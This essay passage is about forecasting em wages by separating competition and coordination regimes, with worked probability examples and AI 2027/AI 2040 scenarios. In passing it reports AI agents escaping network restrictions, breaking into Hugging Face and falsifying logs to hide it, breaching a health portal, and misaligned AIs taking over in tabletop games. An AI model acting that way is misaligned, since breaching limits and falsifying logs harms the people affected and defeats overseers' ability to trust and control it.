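| Human cloning | Probably very little income | Barely visible, since no country does it on a large scale | Adopted similar restrictions |
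| Nuclear power | Some cheap or clean electricity | Visible in countries that use it more | Restricted it heavily in many places, though many reactors still run |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection against armed rivals | Obvious | Limited their spread without stopping it |
| Early industrial machinery | Much of its future income | Obvious to anyone who competed with English factories | Acquired it despite England's bans |
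| Em copying | Possibly most of its future income | Uncertain until some country tries it | No record yet |

Countries have kept to a shared restriction when they lost little by giving up the practice or when nobody could see the loss. They have been less likely to comply when the loss was large and obvious. Four precedents can't establish this as a law, and they don't let us separate the effect of money from the effect of military power. Nuclear weapons spread even though they make no one richer, and a cap on em copying might have to withstand the temptations of both wealth and military power.

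How much a country would lose by banning em copying depends on whether Caplan or Hanson is right about growth. If Caplan is right, refusing ems might resemble refusing nuclear power, at least for the first few decades. If Hanson is right and the em economy doubles every month, fear of blame would not be nearly strong enough to make ministers keep the ban. The growth rate thus determines both how quickly a defector reaches parity with everyone else and whether matching national rules can hold without a treaty.

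The loss from banning em copies becomes easier to see over time. Before anyone has made an em, the loss exists only in forecasts, which experts dispute. Voters can't point to anything they have lost under a ban, and regulators take no risk by adopting another country's ban. Once one country permits copying and its output starts doubling, the loss appears in every country's trade statistics. Imitation is therefore strongest as a restraint before the first state defects, and it is weakest just afterwards, when the other states most need it.

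That creates a timing problem for Hanson's own baseline, because his model of ems assumes low regulation, yet he believes that a world elite greatly over-regulates dangerous technologies. He reconciles the two by expecting the elite's forager values to fade. *The World Forager Elite* says that a fall in these values seems likely in an age of em. In *Staying Like Foragers*, a 2026 Overcoming Bias post, he says that wealth, health, peace and weak selection pressure allow people to indulge those values, and he lists AI among the technologies that elites have over-regulated. In the long run he expects less forager-like societies to replace ours, such as those that descendants of today's Amish might build.

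Hanson tested his account by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify them. Of the past century's changes that they could classify, 89% were towards forager ways, compared with 37% between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models both chose and classified the changes and may have learned the theory from Hanson's earlier writing.

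Even if Hanson's theory is true, it doesn't justify assuming low regulation at the start. A cap would have to come before wages collapse, while people are still rich and the world elite is still strong, and the theory suggests that a cap is fairly likely then. His account of the pandemic, in which most of the world changed policy within weeks, also makes it harder to argue that governments would be too slow. A better defense of the low-regulation baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that the gains from defecting are too large. Countries had less to gain from defecting during the pandemic, since lockdowns were expensive but avoiding them could not have doubled a country's economy.

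Hanson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on values fading. In *this time is always different*, a 2026 Overcoming Bias post, he says that opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some large region for a time, and that outside forces later undid some of these blocks. He adds that a committee able to impose a global pause on AI would need powers that seem "scary huge".

A reader replied in the comments at Overcoming Bias that regional cases can't show what would be lost under a global pause, because other regions carried on in every case. The same objection applies to how long a global block would last. If outsiders ended the regional blocks, those cases are good evidence about a block that leaves out a single capable country, but weak evidence about one with no outsiders. The powers required depend on how many people want to break the rule. Enforcing a cap against a few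 firms that their own governments already dislike is ordinary police work, but enforcing one against a major government would take something closer to Hanson's committee.

### Pauses and talks in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect roughly this from Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, which implies that without an agreement, a developer that worries about the technology will still refuse to stop if stopping means falling behind.

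Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did pause some of their training, although no treaty required them to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI announced a wider pause until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

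The companies were responding to specific failures, as Hanson's theory would predict. But the August pauses lasted only two weeks, about 4% of a year, and a developer that resumes with most of its lead intact has given up very little compared with a state that forgoes an em economy for good. The pauses are better evidence that developers will repair a dangerous system before continuing than that they will let a rival overtake them. They are also decisions by firms, and governments can overrule a firm's decision to pause or to continue.

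In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu said that regulation would become more plausible if AI systems failed in large, visible ways that frightened people into acting. By the autumn of 2026, this had arguably happened. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

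At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identically worded announcements. The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due in November. Neither announcement commits either country to refrain from anything, so the agreement doesn't create a coordination regime for any practice.

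The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He planned to advance the dialogue the following week, when Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet in Shenzhen, but said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

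Even so, an incident channel could encourage the imitation Hanson describes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. If both did this, the two rivals would have similar reporting rules without a treaty requiring them. Their officials would also learn of the same failures at about the same time, and according to Hanson, this leads regulators to tighten rules together.

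Reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than giving up an advantage, though, and the experts VOA interviewed expected notification, not comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, both have a reason to refuse a limit on development, because the United States would be giving up its lead and China its chance of closing the gap.

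## Estimating how likely each regime is and how long it lasts

Two rivals could have an incident channel under either regime, so the summits of 2026 are weak evidence for either. Instead of assuming one regime, a modeller can give each a probability. If her model is set far enough ahead, she also has to consider how long a regime would last once it began.

### Assadi's flow chart

Assadi arranges his three conditions for preventing an evolutionary future in a flow chart. The modeller asks whether there will be a world government. If not, she asks whether states will coordinate strongly without one, and if they won't, whether defence will be so much easier than attack that each state can ignore its competitors. Three answers of "no" lead to an evolutionary future, while a "yes" at any step means only that humanity could avoid one. Replacing the answers with probabilities gives a lower bound:

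P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi offers the calculation to anyone "who likes to make up probabilities and multiply them together", but he doesn't recommend any values. For example, if a modeller chooses 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the bound is 34%. If she is more pessimistic about defence and raises the last number to 0.9, the bound becomes 50%. If she lowers it to 0.3, the bound becomes 17%.

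The later estimates have to be conditional on the earlier answers. If no world government has formed, states probably distrust each other, so strong coordination is less likely than it is in general. A strong defensive advantage, however, may be more likely, because it makes conquest harder and conquest is one route to world government. A modeller who estimates all three independently could therefore set the later ones too high or too low.

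The result is a lower bound because meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that an evolutionary future is avoided. A world government might choose not to limit em copying. It might also try to steer the future and fail, since steering requires knowing a lot about the long-run effects of present actions, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone will ever know enough. In the example, at least one condition holds in 66% of cases. If a quarter of those led to an evolutionary future anyway, the total probability of such a future would be about 50%.

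The bound also depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi says in the interview that he doesn't see how one could be avoided. But competition might happen to push the world somewhere people like, and it might not push the world far for centuries if technology keeps changing too fast for selection to keep up. If the modeller thinks the premise is only 80% likely, her bound drops from 34% to 27%.

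The risk of extinction or AI takeover lowers the bound in a similar way, because the formula assumes that humanity survives and that AI systems outside human control don't seize power first. If there is a 20% chance that either assumption fails, the unconditional bound is 0.8 × 34%, or 27%. But a model of wages in a future society already assumes that the society exists, so it should use 34%.

A modeller of em wages probably wants the probability of a competition regime, which isn't quite the same as that of an evolutionary future. Multiplying only the first two numbers gives a 56% chance that there is neither a world government nor strong coordination. That splits into 34% in which competitors can displace a state that limits copying, and 22% in which such a state can defend itself. The other 44% is coordination of some sort, though not necessarily on copying.

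Assadi says that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of very confident beliefs. If the second and third numbers stay at 0.7 and 0.6, the modeller has to be nearly 98% sure of a world government to get the bound below 1%. The bound also falls below 1% if she is 80% sure of a world government, 80% sure of strong coordination if no world government forms, and 80% sure of strong defence if coordination fails too, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.8%. None of these beliefs sounds extreme, but she would need good, separate evidence for the second and third, because each has to hold even after she learns that the earlier conditions have failed.

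### Evidence for the three numbers

History supports two opposite extrapolations about world government. Life went from single cells to animals to animals that live in groups, and human societies went from bands to cities and large states. Continuing this trend would lead to one government for everybody. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, which supports the opposite extrapolation, and Assadi thinks the trend argument can go either way.

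It is easier to think of ways a world government could form. States might hand over power gradually, as the American states did when they replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a federal constitution. One country might become able to conquer the rest, either by growing unusually fast or by growing at an ordinary rate while its rivals stagnated. Assadi also warns against considering only the candidates that already exist. In the year 600, someone guessing who would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

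For multilateral coordination, Assadi relies mainly on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. States may disagree about who would win because each keeps its strength secret. Even if they agree on the odds, neither can commit itself to keeping a settlement. Suppose both know that one country has a 60% chance of winning, and they consider dividing the disputed territory 60–40. The weaker country can't be sure that the stronger one won't use its 60% to demand the rest. Any agreement to limit em copying would have the same problem if the limit left some states stronger than others.

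States full of rich people may prefer bargaining to fighting. In the interview, Assadi imagines two equally rich people, one of whom could attack the other with a 60% chance of taking everything and a 40% chance of being killed. If each has $1,000, winning might mean having enough to eat, but if each has $1 billion, a second billion changes little and dying means losing a very comfortable life. Assadi adds that this depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra money, which is a fact about present human psychology and could change.

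### Failure and re-formation

The formula treats coordination as something that either happens or doesn't, but Assadi recognizes that it could also end. He points out that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the time before the Earth stops supporting life.

Suppose nearly all states have capped em copying, and the cap has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it survives t years is 0.99^t, which gives it a median life of 69 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. An annual risk that looks small to a politician is therefore almost certain to end the cap within the period many futurist models cover.

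States might also restore the cap. If they have a 0.5% chance of doing so in each year without one, the world alternates between regimes. Coordinated periods last 100 years on average and competitive ones 200, so in the long run the world is coordinated a third of the time. In general, this share is the re-formation rate divided by the sum of the re-formation and failure rates. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the share to a half, and so would doubling the re-formation rate.

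There isn't much evidence for either rate. If world governments formed at 0.5% a year, we would expect about 25 in 5,000 years of recorded history, and there have been none. But for most of that time nobody had the means to govern the whole world. If we count only the 80 or so years since 1945, the chance of seeing none would be 67%, so their absence is only weak evidence against a 0.5% rate.

Charles Galton Darwin doubted that a world government would last more than a few centuries. If we take 300 years as the median, this implies a failure rate of roughly 0.2% a year. The American constitution has lasted since 1789. An institution with a 1% annual chance of failing would have only about a 9% chance of lasting that long. Assadi mentions in Hear This Idea that villages in Japan and Switzerland have shared land for hundreds of years without relying on the police. These cases suggest that some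 institutions have an annual chance of failing well below 1%. But people study them partly because they lasted, and none of them had to restrain rival armies.

A modeller who is uncertain about the failure rate should average the chances of survival under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%. The cap has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years at the lower rate and almost no chance at the higher one, so its overall chance is about 9%. Using the average rate of about 0.9% would give only 0.01%. Nearly all the probability of very long coordination comes from the possibility that it is unusually durable, so a modeller of the distant future should focus on that possibility instead of refining her estimate of the typical case.

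### When one regime is permanent

An **absorbing regime** is one that the world never leaves once it enters. The table shows the chance that the world is coordinated at different dates, using the same rates but different assumptions about permanence.

| Assumption | 30 years | 100 years | 300 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts coordinated; fails at 1% a year and never re-forms | 74% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
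| Starts coordinated; fails at 1% and re-forms at 0.5% | 76% | 48% | 34% | 33% |
| Starts competitive; coordination forms at 0.5% and fails at 1% | 12% | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| Starts competitive; coordination forms at 0.5% and never fails | 14% | 39% | 78% | Almost 100% |

In the top row competition is absorbing, meaning that it never ends once it begins, and in the bottom row coordination is. After 3,000 years, the forecast probability of coordination is almost zero in the top row and almost one in the bottom row, even though the bottom row starts in competition. Doubling the chance that coordination fails or re-forms changes the forecast much less than changing whether one of these events is possible.

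Both regimes could also be absorbing. Suppose the world begins undecided, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that it settles permanently into coordination and a 1% chance that it settles permanently into competition. Half of such worlds settle within about 46 years, and a third eventually become coordinated. The alternating case also gives a third, but there it is the share of its history that every world spends coordinated, not the share of worlds that stay coordinated forever. People alive during the undecided period would have an unusually large influence on what followed.

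### Selection, subsistence and the end of abundance

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that free competition among future minds could gradually eliminate the kinds of being we value, even while it produced ever more capable ones. Minds that used some of their resources for things such as play or friendship would be outcompeted by minds that used everything for growth. His remedy was a singleton, which could change these incentives, for example by taxing the minds that used everything for growth.

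The losses might happen too slowly for anyone to notice. If two groups start out equal and one grows 0.1% a year faster, it makes up 50.7% of the population after 30 years but 95% after 3,000. A tax that reduced the faster group's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year would stop this, as long as the group couldn't move beyond the tax's reach. The tax would also have to last, because selection would resume as soon as the singleton fell.

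Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, argues that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable with many independent agencies at the top. He also says that singletons can be bad or neutral, so the need for a singleton to stop harmful selection doesn't mean that one will form, or that it would use its power to stop that selection.

Hanson's *Age of Em* describes what competition might do to wages soon after ems arrive. In an earlier blog post, *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he argues on more general grounds that present abundance is temporary. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and he estimates that our galaxy would offer only about 10^70 atoms by then. Income growth would reach a factor of 10^70 after about 23,000 years. Growth must therefore nearly stop, while groups that have many children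 will keep having them. Hanson concludes that income per person will fall close to subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it", though he expects people to be basically happy anyway.

He calls our own era the "dreamtime" because we are rich enough to act on false beliefs and on values that don't help us survive. Assadi's example in Hear This Idea is that a subsistence fisherman can't stay wrong for long about where the fish are, while a rich person can be wrong about a distant rebellion without any consequences. On this view, banning nuclear power or having few children is a luxury of a rich society.

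The argument that growth must slow is strong, though value needn't be proportional to the number of atoms. Assadi prefers a version he associates with the engineer Eric Drexler. Under fixed laws of nature, there is probably a best way to do each kind of task, so improvement has to slow as technology approaches it.

The future of population growth is less clear. Bostrom (2009) notes that the world economy had recently grown by about 3% a year and population by just over 1%. But he adds that humans aren't in evolutionary equilibrium, since evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour. Today's low birth rates are therefore weak evidence about birth rates in ten thousand years. However, Assadi recommends a research note arguing that parents passing high fertility on to their children isn't enough to guarantee long-run population growth, and he treats the question as open.

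A reader of *This is the Dream Time* objected in the comments that Hanson assumes everyone will be free to reproduce. The reader expected those in charge to restrict reproduction wherever it caused problems, leaving only some parts of the universe poor and crowded. Hanson's condition about central controls allows for this, so the two disagree about the regime, specifically whether anyone will be able to impose such controls for long enough.

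Hanson expects our descendants to spread across space and split into many local cultures, which would make universal coordination far harder than it is now. Two settlements 100 light years apart need 200 years to exchange a question and an answer, so neither could inspect the other in time to act on a violation. On Hear This Idea, Assadi adds that groups that reach a region early might keep their advantage, and that a race outwards would favour those who care only about spreading. The results of such a race might be impossible to reverse, in which case competition would be absorbing, meaning that it would never end once it began.

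But Hanson also writes that a few coordination choices made in our era might permanently change our descendants' options, which resembles the undecided world described above. His prediction of subsistence depends on nobody making such a choice, or on its effects fading.

Assadi considers the objection that recent history looks nothing like this, since constitutions and religions, for example, have shaped events for centuries. He replies that the modern era may be a short break between two Malthusian periods, one before the industrial revolution and one after growth reaches its limits, when selection could resume. This is more a reason to discount recent history than a reason to expect competition to return.

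### Whether AI could make coordination last

Assadi defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans. He gives several reasons why a society with such AI might keep its institutions for much longer than any earlier society. Values drift now partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because writing preserves only some of what the writer meant. AI systems needn't age, and they could store very detailed information about what their makers wanted. If one drifted, the others might be able to reset it to an earlier state.

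An invented example shows how much copying could help. Suppose five copies of a system enforce the cap on ems. Each has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and at the end of the year the majority repairs any faulty copy. The arrangement fails only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. If their faults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and the arrangement has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a flaw that affects all five, the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls to about 36%. Shared flaws are the main danger because the copies would run the same software, and adding more copies would not remove those flaws.

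Durable AI would preserve a bad regime as effectively as a good one. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be especially stable, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no outside world to give its people other ideas. Hanson has suggested instead that a world government might slowly decay because it lacked competition. Nobody has been able to check which effect is larger.

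AI might also help coordination begin. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show each other their code, or to modify themselves so that they can't break a promise. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", which rival states would build together to enforce an agreement. This would address Fearon's problem, since the stronger country couldn't demand more territory if a machine it didn't control would punish it for trying.

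Assadi isn't convinced that AI systems will be capable of firm commitments. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may be no better at reading or rewriting themselves than we are at reading or rewriting our brains. States would also have to trust machines that their rivals helped to design, and the rigged warhead inspection program shows how well someone can hide a trick in code that experts have read. Technology might help deception more than transparency. Still, he says on Hear This Idea that AI is more likely than humans to be capable of firm commitments, because we know that humans are bad at them and don't yet know what AI will be like.

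He is much more doubtful about agreements between rivals than about the durability of a single authority. If he is right about both, AI would do more to prolong coordination than to start it, and the modeller should lower her failure rate without raising her formation rate much.

### Thirty years and three thousand

In the two rows of the table that begin with competition, the chance of coordination after 30 years is 12% or 14%. Whether coordination can fail hardly matters, because it has had little time to form. A world that starts out coordinated has about a three in four chance of still being coordinated after 30 years. So for a short horizon, the best default is usually the starting regime.

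Over 3,000 years, the starting regime matters only if it is permanent. Suppose the world starts in competition, and the modeller gives a 20% chance that coordination would be permanent once it formed, a 30% chance that competition is already permanent, and a 50% chance that neither is. With the rates in the table, the probability of coordination is about 9% after 30 years and 37% after 3,000. If she reads the arguments about AI and changes these weights to 50%, 30% and 20%, the 30-year figure barely moves, but the 3,000-year figure rises to 57%. Coordination is then the better default for 3,000 years from now, but not for 30.

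Constant rates are probably least realistic when ems first appear. Governments would be paying close attention then, and the chance of a cap might be 20% in one year and close to zero for decades afterwards. A modeller of the first em generation should estimate that chance directly.

The pace of events could change too. If ems ran governments and thought ten times as fast as humans, ten years of politics might fit into one calendar year. A cap with a 1% chance of failing in each year of politics would then have a median life of about 7 calendar years instead of 69, and a 30-year forecast would need the reasoning suited to a 300-year one.

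The probability a modeller needs also depends on what the model is meant to predict. To predict the wage of em accountants in a particular year, she needs the chance that a cap is in force that year. If she is asking whether people will still have recognisably human values, a single lapse might change the answer. Assadi observes that competition can alter what actors want, so even if they later stop competing and choose their future, they choose it with altered values. With a 1% annual failure rate, the chance of at least one lapse within 300 years is 95%, however quickly states restore the cap afterwards.

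## Reporting results separately for each regime

It is more useful for a modeller to publish a conditional forecast for each regime, meaning a forecast of what happens if that regime holds, and to give the probabilities of the regimes separately. If she combines them into a single number, such as a 45% chance that ems will earn subsistence wages, a reader who disagrees with her about politics can't work out what she thinks about wages.

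### Five steps and a worked example

The procedure is short:

1. Define the regimes so that every possible future falls into exactly one of them.
2. Run the model under each regime.
3. State the regime beside every result.
4. Give the probability of each regime separately.
5. Combine the two sets of numbers only if someone asks for a single figure.

The first step needs the most care. Suppose the question is whether em accountants will earn subsistence wages twenty years after the first em, where "subsistence" means no more than four times the cost of hardware, as in Hanson's estimate. The modeller could sort futures by the share of the world's em hardware that is under an enforced cap on copying in that year. She might count less than 10% as competition, more than 95% as coordination and everything else as mixed. Other cut-offs would work, but these cover every case, and two people looking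 at the same world would put it in the same regime. She shouldn't define coordination as a cap that keeps wages high, because then wages under coordination would be high by definition.

The definition of each regime also has to fit the question. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, sorts futures partly by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. That is a sensible way to study who holds power, but it doesn't separate coordination from competition. For example, in one of its "decentralised" endings, the United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws against publishing the most heavily trained models.

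The modeller then runs her model three times. Under competition, she might put the chance of subsistence wages at 70% rather than 100%, because copying might take longer than twenty years to fill the jobs, or the few people with the best scans might hold out for higher pay. Under coordination, she might put it at 5%, since states might still set the cap too high to have any effect. The table combines these results with two different views about politics.

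| Regime | Chance of subsistence wages | First modeller's regime probabilities | Second modeller's regime probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coordination | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **All regimes combined** | | **45%** | **about 26%** |

The first combined figure is 0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 45%. The second is 0.2 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%, or 25.5%. The two modellers agree completely about wages, so arguing about labour markets would not resolve the difference.

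A third modeller might share the first one's view of the politics but think competition less harmful to wages. If she puts the chances at 35%, 25% and 5%, she also gets 26%. She and the second modeller then publish the same number despite disagreeing about nearly all the inputs. A treaty that persuaded both to move ten percentage points of probability from competition to coordination would lower the second modeller's figure to 19%, but the third's only to 23%.

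Combining the regimes' results is even riskier when the result is an amount. If em accountants earn $1 an hour under competition and $20 under a cap, and each regime is equally likely, the average is $10.50. Em accountants don't earn that wage in either regime, so a pension plan designed for it wouldn't suit either regime.

The separate results also show whether the choice of regime matters. If the three chances had been 70%, 68% and 65%, any weighted average of them would lie between 65% and 70%, and the modeller would not need to estimate how likely each regime is.

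### What Hanson's two percentages imply

As Slate Star Codex quotes him, Hanson expected at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed by my analysis" if his book's key assumptions held, and at least 10% unconditionally. Because both figures are lower bounds, dividing 10 by 30 doesn't give the probability he assigned to those assumptions.

This works only if both figures are exact and the book is useless whenever the assumptions fail. Suppose the book would still inform 5% of situations in other futures, because they might also include some of what it covers, such as very fast minds. The total would then reach 10% if the assumptions had a probability of only 20%. If the book were useless in other futures but informed 60% of situations when its assumptions held, a probability of one in six would be enough. Hanson could also have been nearly sure of his assumptions and chosen 10%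 as a very cautious minimum. The two figures therefore don't strictly limit how likely he thought the assumptions were.

They are even weaker evidence of his view on competition, which is only one of those assumptions. Hanson also assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. If he did give the whole set a one in three chance, he might have thought that ems had a 35% chance of coming first and that low regulation would then be 95% likely, or he might have reversed those figures. A reader who wants to know whether Hanson considers competition probable has to look at his arguments about it.

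Slate Star Codex grants that Hanson isn't explicitly overconfident, but finds the book's level of detail odd given such modest numbers, since it has two pages on far-future swear words. I think this complaint is fair for the 30%, but weaker for the 10%.

Describing how ems would swear doesn't make ems any likelier, but it does imply that someone could work out such things from the assumptions.

### Bostrom's conditions

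Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states its results together with the conditions they depend on. According to *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a reading-group guide to the book, the chapter on multipolar scenarios describes a world where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive rapidly, regulation is low, and property rights are strongly protected. In that world, human wages probably fall to around the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Capital earns all the income, and humans who own some capital become very wealthy.

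Not all of these results depend on every condition. Wages would fall even if property were insecure, as long as employers could get the substitutes. But retired humans can live on their shares only if nobody seizes those shares. Someone who doubts property rights will survive should therefore keep the wage forecast and drop the one about wealthy owners, which she can do only because Bostrom listed the conditions.

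His claim about population also depends on how new minds get their resources. If they receive them from a common pool when somebody creates them, the population will probably grow until resources run short. If parents have to support them out of their own wealth, the population need not grow that far. States could adopt this second arrangement as a rule about inheritance, without capping the number of minds.

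The guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to keep complementing human workers. He thinks the people who work well with machines will become extremely wealthy and employ many others as something like personal servants. Cowen disagrees about what happens to wages in a market, so his view is a reason to lower the chance of subsistence wages under competition, but not to change the chance of competition itself.

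### From AI 2027 to Plan A

A forecast can also follow one story to a fork and describe both branches. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. It states that its goal is predictive accuracy and cautions that it isn't recommending anything.

Both branches begin in competition, although their names suggest a comparison between competition and coordination. The group's next scenario makes this clear when it refers readers back to the two endings. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the race ending continues a plan in which American developers go at nearly full speed, while the slowdown ending continues one in which they give up part of their lead over China to work on safety but still intend to win. The two endings therefore show how much the leader's caution matters in a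 race, but not what would happen if the race stopped.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In its main scenario, "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the scenario's central assumption is a joint regulatory regime between America and China, under which each country tracks nearly all AI chips and inspects the other's data centres. Another assumption, which is stipulated rather than predicted, is that America makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when that benefits it. Alexander lists several ways the deal could still fail. Politics could end it, as happened to New START, the last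 nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia. One side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, though the group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to become decisive. Training dangerous AI could also become too cheap to police, the problem that Erdil and Besiroglu raised.

Plan A is a coordinated counterpart to *AI 2027*, but the two scenarios differ in both the regime and the quality of America's decisions, so some of the improvement may come from the decisions. The group's tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, allow a cleaner comparison. Kokotajlo describes about 100 of them in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Most began with a race. In about ten, the organisers stipulated that America and China had already agreed informally on something like Plan A, then let the players act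 as they thought their characters would.

Those ten or so games went much better on average, though some still ended badly. In one, governments limited the chips used for AI development but couldn't see how anyone used them. Safety research made little progress for several years, a new American administration lifted the limits, and AIs that didn't share human goals took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games like this. Players who know they are testing a peace plan may behave better than real governments would, so ten games are weak evidence. But they vary the regime while leaving players free to make mistakes.

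Wage forecasts based on Plan A also need to account for what the two countries restrict. They limit how capable AI becomes and hold economic growth to one doubling a year, but they let AI take over most work. 80,000 Hours reports that in this scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. So coordination on AI development in Plan A protects incomes through a transfer but doesn't protect employment.

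### Outcomes and odds side by side

The supplements to *AI 2040* come close to the five-step procedure. They estimate what would happen under each of several American plans and, separately, how likely each plan is. The table follows Hamamoto's summary. The outcome estimates come from one author, Eli Lifland, who says he is very unsure of the exact values. The odds of each plan are given as the range across five authors.

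| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own developers through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves its leading developer to slow down voluntarily | 40% | 10–20% |
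| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

We can get a rough combined figure by taking the midpoint of each range of odds. The midpoints add up to about 90%, and the rest covers other outcomes, including an indefinite halt. If one of the five plans happens, the chance of avoiding a takeover works out to about 39%. Plans B to D all leave America and China in competition, and the average chance across them is about 35%, roughly half the figure for Plan A.

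But 35% is an average of chances ranging from 25% to 50%, so results differ widely within the competition regime. A report with only two rows, "competition" and "coordination", would not show that moving from Plan D to Plan B gains more than moving from Plan B to Plan A.

The same label can also refer to different conditions. Greenblatt (2025) used a similar set of lettered plans, and put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, puts the risk under its own Plan A at 19–30%. He may have become more pessimistic, but the plans also differ. The 2025 version involves ten years of extensive safety work, whereas Lifland's 72% covers cases in which governments attempt the plan and carry it out badly. A modeller of em wages should therefore specify whether her results assume that states try to coordinate or that they coordinate well.

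80,000 Hours gives Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance, while Hamamoto's range is 3–15%. 80,000 Hours' looser wording may account for the difference.

### Climate scenarios and the budget baseline

Climate scientists have argued about this for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future emissions without assigning them probabilities. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. Using them, the IPCC projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

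The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in Nature that year. He argued that governments need to know whether 5.8°C is a serious possibility or a remote one, and that if the experts didn't give probabilities, people who knew less would guess them. Two of the scenario authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that probabilities suit natural systems, which scientists can measure repeatedly, better than they suit future societies. They said that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and that invented probabilities could make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

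Schneider was right about the guessing. Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had published a probability range for warming that treated the scenarios as equally likely, since they had no better weights to use. With equal weights, the probability of each kind of scenario depends on how many of that kind the scenario writers happened to include. If a modeller published three competitive em scenarios and one coordinated scenario, a reader who weighted them equally would give competition a 75% probability.

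Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point, because a precise probability for a political choice can look like a measurement. Ranges help avoid this. The first modeller might put competition at 40–60%, which, with the mixed regime fixed at 30%, gives a combined figure between about 39% and 52%.

Later, a scenario's label caused a similar problem. RCP8.5 is a pathway of very high greenhouse gas concentrations that climate modellers adopted as the top of a range. Many researchers called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast of what will happen without new policies. In *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow more than fivefold by 2100. It implied nearly 5°C of warming, compared with about 3°C under existing policies. They asked researchers to keep using it to study extreme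 risks, but to label it an unlikely worst case.

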